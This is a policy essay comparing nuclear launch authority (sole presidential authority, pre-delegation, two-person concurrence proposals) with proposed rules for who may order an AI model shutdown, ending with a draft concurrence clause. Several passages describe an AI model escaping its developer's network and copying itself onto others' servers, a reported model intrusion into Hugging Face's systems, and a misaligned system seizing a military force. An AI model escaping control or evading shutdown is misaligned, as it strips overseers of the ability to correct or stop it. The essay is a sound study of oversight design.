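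Coded locks stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a weapon. But if the code cannot reach a legitimate crew during an attack, the lock also stops the president from using it. Feaver calls this failing "impotent" rather than failing safe. Giving more people the codes in advance solves that problem but increases the chance that somebody uses a weapon without permission. He sees no permanent solution, because the right balance shifts with technology and the adversary.

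Defenders of sole authority use the dilemma to argue against a second approver. Whitlark (2019) argues in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* that if a president ordered a launch and Congress was slow to authorize it, the "always" half would fail. That is true, but the "never" half, as Feaver defines it, covers only accidental and unauthorized use, and an order from the president is by definition authorized. A reckless presidential order, which is what Murphy and Markey feared, would therefore satisfy both halves. Unless "never" also covers orders that no sensible president would give, a second approver appears to weaken the "always" half without strengthening the "never" half.

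### A threat that adversaries believe

Whitlark argues mainly from deterrence, which works by convincing an adversary that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. One person can decide faster than the 535 members of Congress, and in secret. If adversaries came to doubt that the United States could decide in time, they might risk an attack. Allies that rely on US protection and had the same doubt might build their own nuclear weapons. A CSIS brief reports a similar concern that "dual-key" arrangements, in which a cabinet member or congressional leader would also have to agree, could delay a response and make it less certain.

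Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, applied the argument to first use. He said Saddam Hussein may have held back his chemical and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War because he could not rule out a nuclear response. All three witnesses agreed that this "calculated ambiguity" was still useful.

The deterrence argument is weakest for retaliation, where the need for speed seems most obvious. Markey's bill left the president free to answer a nuclear attack, so it would not have slowed retaliation. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, added that the United States keeps missiles on submarines so that a president would not have to decide within minutes, and Feaver agreed. *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, an article in War on the Rocks, likewise observes that a strategy of retaliatory punishment does not necessarily depend on a quick response.

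That leaves the threat to use nuclear weapons first, usually to protect an ally. Here Whitlark makes a good argument against requiring a vote in Congress. She doubts that any president could win one in today's partisan climate, even with unlimited time, and an adversary who realized this might not believe the threat. The argument is much weaker against requiring the consent of one additional official, who could join the president's emergency call and vote in private.

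### Paralysis and pre-delegation

An attack on Washington could kill the president before the president orders a launch. If a launch also required a second person's consent, the enemy could prevent it by killing either of them. This is a sound argument against requiring a second person's consent, but it does not favor giving only one person the power to launch.

If each official has a one-in-ten chance of being dead or unreachable, independently of the others, a system with one decision-maker fails 10 percent of the time. If two officials must both agree, it fails 19 percent of the time, since losing either is enough. If either of two officials can act alone, it fails only 1 percent of the time. In a real attack the chances would not be independent, because one bomb could kill everyone in the capital, so the backup official has to be outside it.

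Cold War presidents used that third arrangement, pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, such as the president's death. The National Security Council's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (1956) left any authorization "given in advance" to the president. Eisenhower approved pre-delegation instructions in May 1957. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes early drafts, which suggest that officials considered cases such as a sea or air attack on US territory that left no time to consult the president.

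*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. According to the paper, up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the NATO commander in Europe had prior permission to use them if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. A later plan, Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended limiting the response to the country responsible, and keeping it non-nuclear if the attack had been conventional.

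Feaver and Geers see three advantages in pre-delegation. It costs almost nothing, whereas communications that could survive any attack would be prohibitively expensive. It is faster than the legal line of succession, which could pass the presidency to a cabinet member who knew little about nuclear war. And since the president writes the conditions under which commanders may act, civilians keep legal authority over what the commanders do.

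The main drawback is that a commander with this permission must also have everything needed to launch, and so could make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below. Commanders can also delegate the authority further than the president intended. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, the admiral in charge of the Pacific passed his permission on to officers below him because his headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with both Washington and his ships.

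The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these permissions in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remain. For at least two decades, the fear of paralysis led US presidents to spread nuclear authority among more people. Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that every nuclear-armed state hands over the physical ability to use its weapons at some point, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. The fear of paralysis is therefore a reason to oppose giving a second person a veto, but it is also a reason to want several people who can act.

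### One elected civilian

Rubio told the hearing that Americans choosing a president consider whether they trust that person with nuclear weapons. Feaver said of a president under attack that the electorate "chose him to make that decision". Sole authority also makes it clear who ordered a strike if it turns out to be a disaster.

In *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, Trachtenberg (2021), a former senior Pentagon official, connects sole launch authority to civilian control of the military. He quotes Alexander Hamilton's view that directing a war calls for "the exercise of power by a single hand". Trachtenberg was responding to reports that General Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told commanders to make sure he was involved if anyone called about a launch. Trachtenberg feared people would conclude that a launch needed the chairman's approval. Such a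 veto would let a general overrule the elected president.

That is a good reason to deny generals a veto, but it does not apply to Udall's proposal, because the vice president is a civilian elected on the same ticket as the president. The electoral argument also has gaps, because a second-term president cannot run again and no election can stop an order that takes minutes to carry out. For an unfit president, Trachtenberg points to the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet transfer power to the vice president. They would have to act before the president gave the order.

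Defenders of sole authority can take some reassurance from how past presidents behaved. Kos and Gibbons found that most presidents were horrified when they saw the plans for nuclear war, and that even those who made nuclear threats tried to avoid using the weapons. But only 14 people have held this power since 1945, a small sample for predicting how the next one will act.

The last argument is that a president who decides alone still needs others to carry out the order. Feaver and Kehler both relied on officers' duty to refuse illegal orders. If they are right, sole authority already includes a check against illegal orders, but not against lawful, reckless ones.

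### The strongest case for a single AI official

The 2017 witnesses did not discuss AI, so any AI version of their case is an analogy. The most persuasive one involves a model that has escaped its developer's network and is copying itself onto other people's servers. The developer can switch off only the copies it runs, and more copies move out of reach while officials confer, until a shutdown order achieves very little. In this respect, delay could be worse than in the nuclear case, where a president who waits out a missile attack still has submarines. An official who waits too long to order a shutdown may have lost the only tool available.

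An OpenAI model has already broken into Hugging Face's systems, which is the first step toward the imagined case. The model would still have to copy itself there and keep running.

A single official would also give companies one known contact. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. If the Commerce Department told a developer's night staff to stop a model, while the Department of Homeland Security told them to keep it running because hospitals depend on it, the staff should not have to decide which department is in charge. With one named official, a company could agree in advance on how to verify an order, much as the Pentagon command center checks the president's code. The company would also know whom to call if its own engineers saw something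 alarming.

A single decision-maker is also easier to blame for failing to act in a real emergency. Such a failure leaves no signed order to show who was responsible. If three officials must agree before anyone can act, each can wait for the other two and later blame them for the delay. An official who holds the power alone cannot do this, and so has a strong reason to read the evidence promptly.

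### Testing the arguments for AI

The closest published test of this kind is Feaver and Geers's study of whether nuclear pre-delegation would suit cyber conflict. They found that nuclear and cyber attacks both come fast and by surprise, and that few political leaders understand the technology in either case. But it is often hard to tell who launched a cyberattack, and the damage is usually far smaller than that of a nuclear war. They concluded that advance permission made most sense for defensive measures, such as blocking malicious traffic, which a defender can take without knowing who the attacker is. Their subject was people attacking networks, but the same distinctions help with AI.

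#### Deterrence

The deterrence argument has no obvious counterpart in AI. It depends on an adversary who holds back after watching how the United States makes decisions. A runaway model is not known to respond to U.S. procedures in that way, and if one did, the prospect of a quick shutdown might lead it to evade detection. Developers are a better candidate, since they may take more care if they expect the government to act. But a company that fears losing its product will fear an order that takes a day almost as much as one that takes a minute. This gap matters a great deal because deterrence was Kehler's and Whitlark's main reason for rejecting a second approver.

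#### Paralysis

The worry about delay also applies to AI, as does the history of pre-delegation. If a model could spread within minutes, even a cabinet secretary acting alone would be too slow. Feaver and Geers similarly argue that cyberattacks often do damage before a commander can collect any evidence, so some defensive responses have to be automatic. They also note that system administrators already have the authority to protect their own networks.

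An AI developer's engineers are in a similar position because they can stop their own model without waiting for a federal order. The fastest arrangement would be to agree in advance on when those engineers must act, and to name government deputies who could give the order if the secretary were unreachable. A developer might still refuse to stop a profitable model, so the government would need its own power to stop it. But the need for speed is a reason to let more people act, as it was under Eisenhower.

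#### A known contact and clear blame

Having one contact is useful, but it does not require one decision-maker. Two officials could agree on an order and send it through a single office, and a company would have to obey orders only from that office. The nuclear system already works this way in part, with the president making the decision and a separate command center transmitting it.

The argument that a single decision-maker makes blame clear is better, although the events of June 2026 count against it. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic, but when Congress asked about the analysis behind it, Kessler pointed to another part of the department. A single signature shows who gave an order, but not who checked the evidence. Requiring each official to record a separate judgment could show both.

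#### An appointed decision-maker

The electoral argument applies least well to AI. The AI bills would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security or the Commerce Department, whose heads are not elected, so Rubio's claim that voters have already judged the person holding the power would be false. Voters could punish a bad shutdown decision only by voting against the president or the president's party, in an election about many other things.

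A secretary is answerable in other ways. The Senate confirms the appointment, congressional committees can demand testimony, courts can strike down an order, and the president can dismiss the secretary at any time. In some respects, a secretary is supervised more closely than a president. But this supervision depends on other people's judgment, and most of it comes after the order. Feaver and Rubio argued that being chosen by voters entitles a president to decide alone, which doesn't apply to an appointed secretary.

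Congress could instead give the decision to the president. This would restore accountability to voters, but the president would have to rely on advisers to understand the evidence and might be slower to reach than a designated official. Hamilton's argument would offer little support for this choice, since he was writing about directing a war and most AI shutdowns would be orders to a private company.

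Lieu has sponsored a bill that would require the president to get a declaration of war from Congress before a nuclear first strike, and another that would let one secretary order an AI shutdown after consulting two colleagues. The two positions are compatible because a shutdown, unlike a nuclear strike, can usually be undone.

The constitutional objection to a second approver also largely does not apply to the shutdown power. Feaver and McKeon were reluctant to interfere with powers the president holds as commander in chief. A homeland security or commerce secretary would hold the shutdown power only through an act of Congress, and that act could require another official to agree.

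## The case for requiring a second person to agree

In 1974, during the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs to check with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on any emergency order from Richard Nixon, even one to launch nuclear weapons. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, point out that Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene, and that nobody knows what would have happened if Nixon had ordered an attack. Schlesinger was improvising a requirement that a second official agree. Several later proposals would write such a requirement into the rules, so that everyone in the chain of command would know about it before a crisis.

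### Who would have to agree

Five days after the 2017 Senate hearing, Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed requiring two certifications for a nuclear first use. The defense secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. The Pentagon command center would hold the order until it had both. Betts and Waxman developed the idea in a longer article in 2018.

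Betts and Waxman worry about a president who orders a strike without thinking it through and about officers who refuse a president's order. They think refusal without clear legal backing is an unreliable safeguard and damages civilian control of the military. The attorney general's certificate would tell officers whether they had grounds to refuse. The defense secretary's certificate would also help guard against a forged order, whether from hackers or from an unhinged aide carrying the nuclear football. Betts and Waxman hope this will win over people who care more about a reliable arsenal than about restraining presidents.

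Gronlund and her colleagues would require the next two people in the line of presidential succession, normally the vice president and the speaker of the House, to agree to any nuclear attack, whether first use or retaliation. "No one person should be able to order a nuclear attack," Gronlund said in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol*. The president would still choose the attack option, and the other two could only accept or veto it, so the three would not negotiate over targets. Each would have to judge whether the president was mentally fit and whether the attack was lawful.

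The plan relies on an existing system. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) continuously tracks everyone in the line of succession so that the command center can find the new president if the current one dies. The vice president already has a separate football. Gronlund and her colleagues argue that if the government trusts this system to transfer launch authority during an attack, it should also trust it to connect two people by phone.

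The law professor Dakota Rudesill's *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) includes a draft statute, the Nuclear Forces Control Act, that would set conditions on a president's launch order without requiring anyone else's consent. The president would have to find in writing that the strike was legal and militarily necessary in extreme circumstances, and report the finding to congressional leaders before the strike if time allowed. If no nuclear attack on the United States or its allies was imminent, the president would also have to find that officials had carefully evaluated the alternatives and that non-nuclear weapons would not succeed. The secretaries of state and defense and the attorney general would each report separately to Congress. Anyone who knowingly helped carry out an order that broke these conditions could face up to five years in prison.

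Rudesill also outlines a stronger version, in which either the defense secretary or the director of national intelligence would have to certify independently that an imminent threat existed before a president could rely on it. This would stop a president from inventing or wildly exaggerating a threat.

The Markey–Lieu bill, numbered H.R. 669 and S. 192 in the current Congress, would give Congress the decision on first use of nuclear weapons. Singh (2018) notes in *Unchecked and Unbalanced* that a declaration of war would have to authorize nuclear weapons specifically. Congress last declared war in 1942. The bill would also bar a nuclear reply to a biological, chemical or cyber attack, however devastating, unless Congress voted for one. The version introduced in 2017 had 81 House cosponsors, only one of them a Republican. The Senate rejected an earlier attempt by Senator William Fulbright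 in 1972 by 68 votes to 10.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, called the bill "a good step" in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* but saw a gap. If Congress's original declaration of war allowed nuclear weapons, the president would apparently not need a second vote, even for an ill-conceived strike years into the war. Blair thought adding people to the chain of command could address this problem.

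Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn have also issued a statement on who may order a nuclear strike. NTI's *Nuclear Use Authority*, which introduces the statement, argues that US policy on this is still rooted in the Cold War and that this raises the risk of an accident or a mistake.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Uses covered | If someone cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
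| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general | First use | A designee certifies instead |
| Gronlund and colleagues | Next two officials in the line of succession | First use and retaliation | President plus one other, then president alone |
| Rudesill, draft statute | Nobody, but the president must report a finding | First use and retaliation | The written finding can follow the strike |
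| Rudesill, stronger version | Defense secretary or director of national intelligence | Uses justified by an imminent threat | Congress could waive the step if an attack is under way |
| Markey–Lieu bill | Congress | First use | No vote means no first strike |

The strength of each check depends largely on what happens when the second person can't be reached. Officers have had trouble reaching senior officials in past exercises and false alarms. Gronlund and her colleagues suggest letting the president act alone when nobody else answers. An enemy then couldn't stop the United States from launching by killing the second person, but a reckless president would have a reason to call when the others are out of contact. The command center would therefore have to decide, without the president's involvement, whether the calls had failed.

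Gronlund and her colleagues think three people could take part in the decision even in the ten minutes or less available for launch under attack. That seems optimistic, because in that time two officials would have to understand the warning and judge both the president's fitness and the legality of the strike. The officials would probably defer to the president. The plan would do more good in a slower crisis, and Gronlund and her colleagues also recommend giving up launch under attack.

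### The commander-in-chief objection

Many critics say that Congress cannot constitutionally interfere with a president's choice of weapons. The historical argument for this view, as Singh explains it, starts with the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which let Congress both make rules for the armed forces and direct their operations. In 1787, the framers of the present Constitution kept the power to make rules but left out the power to direct operations. This suggests that operations belong to the president, and choosing a weapon during a war looks like an operational decision.

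Rudesill replies that Congress has often limited how presidents use forces it has already paid for. During the naval war with France in the late 1790s, Congress allowed the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The president also ordered the seizure of ships sailing from French ports, and in 1804 the Supreme Court held that this went beyond the law. Other statutes restrict the use of troops at polling places and in law enforcement. Rudesill thinks it makes no sense to let Congress restrict all the armed forces in these ways but not their most destructive weapon.

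This reply supports the Markey–Lieu bill better than it supports requiring a second signature. Congress has a long record of saying when the president may use force, but giving a subordinate the power to block the commander in chief is more unusual. Rudesill concedes that even lawyers who accept broad congressional powers would contest it.

Singh defends the Betts and Waxman plan by arguing that the defense secretary and the attorney general would not share in the president's decision. The defense secretary would only confirm where the order came from, and the attorney general would only confirm that it was legal. That makes the plan easier to defend, but an attorney general who thought a strike was lawful yet disastrous would have to certify it. The reckless but lawful order that worried senators in 2017 would still go through, unless the attorney general stretched the meaning of "legal"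 to stop it.

Gronlund and her colleagues face the same difficulty, since their two officials could veto an order only on the grounds that the president was unfit or the attack was unlawful. A speaker's veto might also be unconstitutional. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not use a "legislative veto" to overturn executive decisions without passing a law. Singh thinks the Markey–Lieu bill resembles such a veto, but the comparison is weak because the bill would require Congress as a whole to act in advance. A veto by the speaker alone looks much more vulnerable to a challenge under *Chadha*.

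Betts and Waxman would prefer that a president adopt a concurrence requirement voluntarily, which would avoid the constitutional dispute. Rudesill wants a statute because presidents can waive their own rules. Singh adds that a determined president might also ignore a statute that the White House considered unconstitutional. The courts have usually stayed out of disputes over war powers, so they might never settle the question. A statute would then matter mainly to the officers who received the order, because they could point to a missing certificate instead of arguing with the president about the law of armed conflict.

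### Firing the second person

Gronlund and her colleagues object to relying on cabinet members because a president could fire one who refused to agree, and then keep firing replacements until one agreed.

In October 1973, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre, President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Solicitor General Robert Bork, who was next in line, then fired Cox.

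Singh uses the same story to defend concurrence. Nixon got his way, but the scandal crippled his presidency, and fear of a similar one might make a president think again. "A political massacre would be infinitely preferable to a nuclear one," Singh writes. That fear would deter a president who still cared about political survival, but perhaps not one who was drunk, panicking or convinced that the country had hours left. Even then, each refusal would delay a launch, giving the vice president and cabinet time to transfer power under the 25th Amendment.

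Rudesill's draft makes it harder for a president to find a willing replacement. If an official named in the draft was dismissed or unavailable, the job would pass to the next Senate-confirmed official in that department's order of succession. The president could still dismiss one official after another, but could not add a loyalist to the list that day. Rudesill suggests that if a president had removed the whole civilian leadership of the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office, the stronger version of the statute could lock the weapons until the president left office or came to their senses.

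The president cannot fire the vice president or the speaker, which is the main strength of the plan from Gronlund and her colleagues. But both have their own interests. A speaker from the opposing party might refuse for partisan reasons, and a vice president would take over if the president were removed. Rudesill considers the vice president's ambition useful. Under the draft statute, the vice president would coordinate any review of nuclear options, so a president who skipped the review would give a potential successor an argument for removal.

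#### Would an appointee refuse?

A president who expected to need a signature could appoint people who would always give it. Singh admits that requiring concurrence might encourage presidents to fill these posts with hacks or relatives, and relies on the Senate to examine nominees more carefully. This safeguard is weak when the president's party controls the Senate.

At present, officials who have doubts about a strike must speak up to stop it. The emergency call is their last chance to change the president's mind before the Pentagon prepares the formal order, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. If they say nothing, the order goes ahead. Under a concurrence requirement, the strike could not proceed until the second person agreed, so even a timid attorney general could delay it by asking for another briefing or taking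 an hour to read the file.

Requiring a second person to agree helps more against some presidents than others. Rudesill distinguishes a "rogue" president, who orders a strike with no justification, from a "precipitous" one, who orders it before anyone has properly examined it. An ordinary political appointee could probably slow down a precipitous president, but a rogue president who had spent two years choosing a compliant cabinet would probably get the required signatures.

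### Does a second signature weaken deterrence?

Charlie Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, answered Betts and Waxman within days. In *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), he says the existing system has helped deter the use of nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. Nobody has used them since 1945, but it is hard to attribute that to sole authority, because deterrence also held during the roughly two decades of the Cold War when several commanders had advance permission to launch.

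Betts and Waxman reply that their requirement would not apply under enemy attack, so it could not delay retaliation. It could still delay a preemptive strike, which a president orders because an enemy appears about to launch. Singh thinks this may be the only kind of first use in which a short delay would matter.

Rudesill deals with preemption by defining an attack as imminent if it is "reasonably possible within the next 72 hours". An adversary's mere possession of nuclear weapons would not count. A president with good intelligence about launch preparations could then act without the full review of alternatives. But the definition is so broad that an attack might be "reasonably possible" every day of a tense week with North Korea.

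A vote in Congress would cause more trouble, since one chamber might authorize a strike while the other refused, and Singh fears that an adversary would act before the debate ended. Two officials could keep a refusal secret. The 1991 Gulf War, which Senator Rubio used as an example in 2017, suggests why secrecy matters. Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones, but the administration had already privately ruled out a nuclear response. If the warning worked, it did so even though the administration didn't intend to carry it out, so a secret refusal by an attorney general would not have undermined it.

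Singh takes the risk of a public split in the cabinet more seriously. A president who could not get a signature during a crisis would have to back down or fire a senior official, and the adversary might see the dismissal. Singh still prefers concurrence to sole authority, because the framers of the Constitution rejected letting one person start a war. An adversary might well exploit a public split, but it could also stop the United States from starting a war by mistake.

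### How other countries divide the decision

Several nuclear-armed states involve more people in launch decisions than the United States does. Singh groups Britain, France and North Korea with the United States as highly centralized, and describes China, Israel, India and Pakistan as more collective. Russia seems to fall in between, though outsiders can't easily tell exactly who has authority. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, almost every nuclear state claims to follow some form of the two-person rule. Many give an important role to a civilian defense chief or the head of the general staff. Some also automatically transfer launch authority if the leader is killed or incapacitated.

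India and Pakistan are the most useful comparison, because they are neighbors whose missiles could reach each other within minutes. If both can maintain deterrence with more collective arrangements, requiring a second person to agree would not obviously undermine it. But nobody outside these governments can check how the arrangements would work in a war, and a committee may approve whatever its most powerful member wants. The United States also uses its arsenal to protect dozens of allies, on a scale that none of the four states with more collective arrangements can match. Its threat to strike first on an ally's behalf is the one that a second approver would be most likely to weaken.

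### The war with Iran

The debate became much more urgent in 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The Arms Control Association's *Illegal U.S.-Israel Attacks Not Justifiable on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026) condemned the attack the same day, partly because Congress had not authorized it. In April, Donald Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not meet his demands. Amnesty International USA's *Joint Letter of 200+ Organizations and Experts* (2026) responded that this might amount to a threat of genocide. In May, Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) argued that the war had raised the nuclear risk because of the president's psychology.

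By October, campaigners were responding to what they described as repeated threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran after the midterm elections. Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump’s threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026), dated 28 October, asked organizations to join a statement to Congress that more than 70 had already signed. The organizers, who included two physicians' groups, hoped to provoke enough public reaction to influence the president's decision.

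Two days later the number of groups had passed 200, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). It quoted a warning that even one nuclear weapon "would destroy a taboo that has held since Nagasaki". On 2 November, the day before the election, the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson warned that Trump might consider a nuclear strike. People across the political spectrum then called on Trump to rule it out and on Congress to act, Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026) reported. A week after the election, a coalition of 74 groups asked Congress to block funding for the war, according to Guerra's *74 Groups Urge Congress* (2026), an announcement for the campaign group Win Without War.

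Campaigners feared that the president would use nuclear weapons first, in the middle of a conventional war, after weeks of public threats. This is close to the case that worried Greg Weaver, in which a president behaves erratically during a war. The argument that a launch decision must be fast barely applies here, since there was time for two signatures and probably for a vote. No official had the power to withhold consent, so the campaigners had to appeal to Congress and the public.

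The war also exposes weaknesses in the proposals. Trump had attacked Iran without authorization from Congress, so he might also have disputed a law requiring its vote on using nuclear weapons, though officers receiving the order would at least have known about the law. Under the Betts and Waxman plan, the defense secretary's certificate would have come from Pete Hegseth, a Trump appointee. Win Without War wanted Congress to impeach Hegseth, so his signature would have done little to reassure the group.

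Rudesill's draft might have helped more than its lack of a veto suggests. The Arms Control Association saw no imminent nuclear threat from Iran when the war began. If there was still none in November, the draft would have required the president to report a finding that non-nuclear weapons could not protect vital US interests. With American aircraft already bombing Iran, officials would have struggled to defend that finding in writing.

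Public opinion would not necessarily stop a president from ordering a nuclear strike. Singh cites a 2017 survey experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike could spare large numbers of US troops. A majority said they would support bombing an Iranian city even if it killed 100,000 civilians. Singh concludes that a president who used nuclear weapons first might have little to fear from impeachment. This strengthens the case for a check before the order rather than after it.

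### A concurrence clause for AI

None of these authors wrote about AI shutdowns, so their ideas apply to the AI Kill Switch Act only by analogy. Ted Lieu sponsors both that bill and the nuclear one, but the AI bill has no findings or statement of purpose to explain why he treats the two powers differently.

One good reason to treat an AI shutdown differently from a nuclear strike, besides the fact that a shutdown can usually be undone, is the effect of disagreement among officials. Under the nuclear bill, the United States does not strike first if Congress disagrees over whether to do so. Under the AI bill, the homeland security secretary can shut a model down even if colleagues disagree. Both rules favor caution, if caution means not launching a missile and not running a suspect model. Requiring concurrence would reverse the result for AI, because the model would keep running until everyone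 agreed to shut it down. This is the biggest difficulty in applying the nuclear reformers' argument to AI.

#### Changing the wording

If Congress changed "in consultation with" to "with the concurrence of" in the emergency clause of the U.S. House text, both the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence would have to agree that an incident had occurred. This would create a three-person rule, under which any one person could block a finding by refusing or failing to answer.

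Suppose the bill had been law during the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, and the homeland security secretary had wanted to shut down the OpenAI model. The commerce secretary might have objected that the bill's exclusion for testing applied. As the bill stands, the homeland security secretary could have rejected the objection and issued the order. If the bill had required the commerce secretary to agree, the objection would have blocked the order until the officials resolved it. Blocking the order would have been valuable if the objection was right, but dangerous if it was wrong and the model was still moving through other companies' systems.

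The new wording would cover only the finding, and the homeland security secretary would still choose the response alone. A second official who agreed that something had gone wrong might think a complete shutdown excessive but could not block it. To prevent overreaction, Congress would need to require the second official to agree to the order as well, at least for a full shutdown.

#### Choosing the second person

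A second person is useful only if they can understand the evidence and feel free to refuse. The commerce secretary can get the better technical evidence through CAISI, the department's model-testing center. But under the rival bills, the department would also approve models for release. Confirming that an approved model had escaped control would mean admitting that the department had made a mistake, so the secretary would be strongly tempted to wait for more evidence.

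The director of national intelligence is a better choice among the officials the bill already names. The director neither regulates nor promotes the AI industry and does not work for the homeland security secretary. The director's staff could check the company's account against other intelligence, for example on whether a foreign government was behind the incident. The staff would need access to CAISI's engineers, because a director who could not follow the technical evidence would probably defer to whoever presented it.

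But the president can dismiss both officials. Requiring a second official to agree would therefore help against a secretary who panicked or trusted a bad source, but much less against a president who wanted to punish an AI company or protect a favored one. For this reason, the nuclear reformers proposed involving officials the president cannot fire. The vice president would qualify, but has no particular knowledge of AI and usually has strong reasons to support the president.

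A federal judge would be more independent. Rudesill describes a model from surveillance law. Before the government may carry out certain kinds of intelligence collection, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence must certify it, and a special court must approve the certifications. A judge on call could decide whether the evidence supported a finding that an AI incident had occurred. Judges already approve search warrants at short notice, and an order to a private company is much closer to their normal work than a missile launch. The Kill Switch Act allows a company to go to court after a shutdown. Congress could instead let the director approve an order immediately and require a judge's approval to continue it beyond a few days.

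#### If the second person is missing

Simply changing the bill's wording to require the director of national intelligence's agreement would provide no fallback. The bill would also need to say who could agree instead if the director was on a plane or had resigned that morning. Otherwise the homeland security secretary might have no lawful way to act, and officials would waste time arguing over whether an acting director counted.

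Rudesill's vacancy clause would deal with a resignation or dismissal, but an AI version would also need to bar one person from filling both roles in the decision. Presidents sometimes give one person two jobs, so a homeland security secretary could also be acting director of national intelligence.

For an official who simply cannot be reached, the plan from Gronlund and her colleagues suggests letting the first person act alone. AI allows a safer version of this, because an order to suspend a model can expire. A redrafted clause might read as follows, with time limits that are only illustrations:

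> A finding or a shutdown order takes effect when the Director of National Intelligence concurs in writing. If the duty officer cannot reach the Director, or the next Senate-confirmed official in the Director's office, within one hour, the Secretary may act alone. The order then lapses after 48 hours unless one of those officials concurs. A refusal does not count as a failure to respond. No person may concur in his or her own finding.

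The duty officer would log the calls, so that a secretary who expected a refusal could not just pretend to have called. The sentence about refusals is just as important, because without it a secretary whom the director refused could treat the director as unavailable and shut down the model alone.

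## The case against using nuclear command as a model for AI

Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She also co-wrote *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each president has handled launch authority. She observes that people have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have prevailed.

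The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons gives little reason by itself to prefer one policy over another, because people use it to support opposite ones. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended racing to advanced AI through a program like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Others cite nuclear weapons as a reason for restraint. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounted.

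Gibbons does find the analogy useful in one way, because it draws attention to the danger of one person making a decision with enormous consequences. She likens the president's sole authority to the power of company heads, such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Unlike the harm from a nuclear strike, this harm would come later, when people use the model maliciously.

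Gibbons compares launch authority with releasing AI models, not with stopping them. Extending her argument to shutdowns suggests that the nuclear lesson depends heavily on who is compared to the president. If the lone decision-maker is the company head who releases a model, an official who can shut it down is a check on sole authority, much like the second person whom nuclear reformers want. Requiring another official to agree to the shutdown would weaken that check. If the lone decision-maker is the official, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was in June 2026, the nuclear lesson favors requiring a second official's agreement.

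### Published comparisons

Hardly anyone has published a direct comparison between the power to shut down an AI model and the power to launch nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, argues more broadly that nuclear policy can teach governments how to control AI and keep humans accountable. The podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Deciding who can order a shutdown would be part of that domestic work.

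The closest comparison is *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought. It describes armies in which autonomous systems replace soldiers who could have questioned or refused an order. Control then becomes concentrated in a few people or machines at the top, and a single hacker, coup plotter or misaligned system could seize much of the force.

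Torges suggests borrowing several safeguards from nuclear command. Codes and hardened communications would ensure that the force acts only on genuine orders. Limits on how much of the force one person or machine can reach would keep a breach from compromising all of it. Requiring more than one party to commit the force would guard against a bad decision at the top. Commanders have good reason to want the codes and limits because these protect their own control, but they often resist sharing the decision.

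Torges writes about orders to use force, so the safeguards only partly apply to a shutdown. Secure codes would help with either kind of order. But limiting how much one person can control is a reason not to give one official the power to stop every large model in the country, even with a cosigner.

### Private owners and private staff

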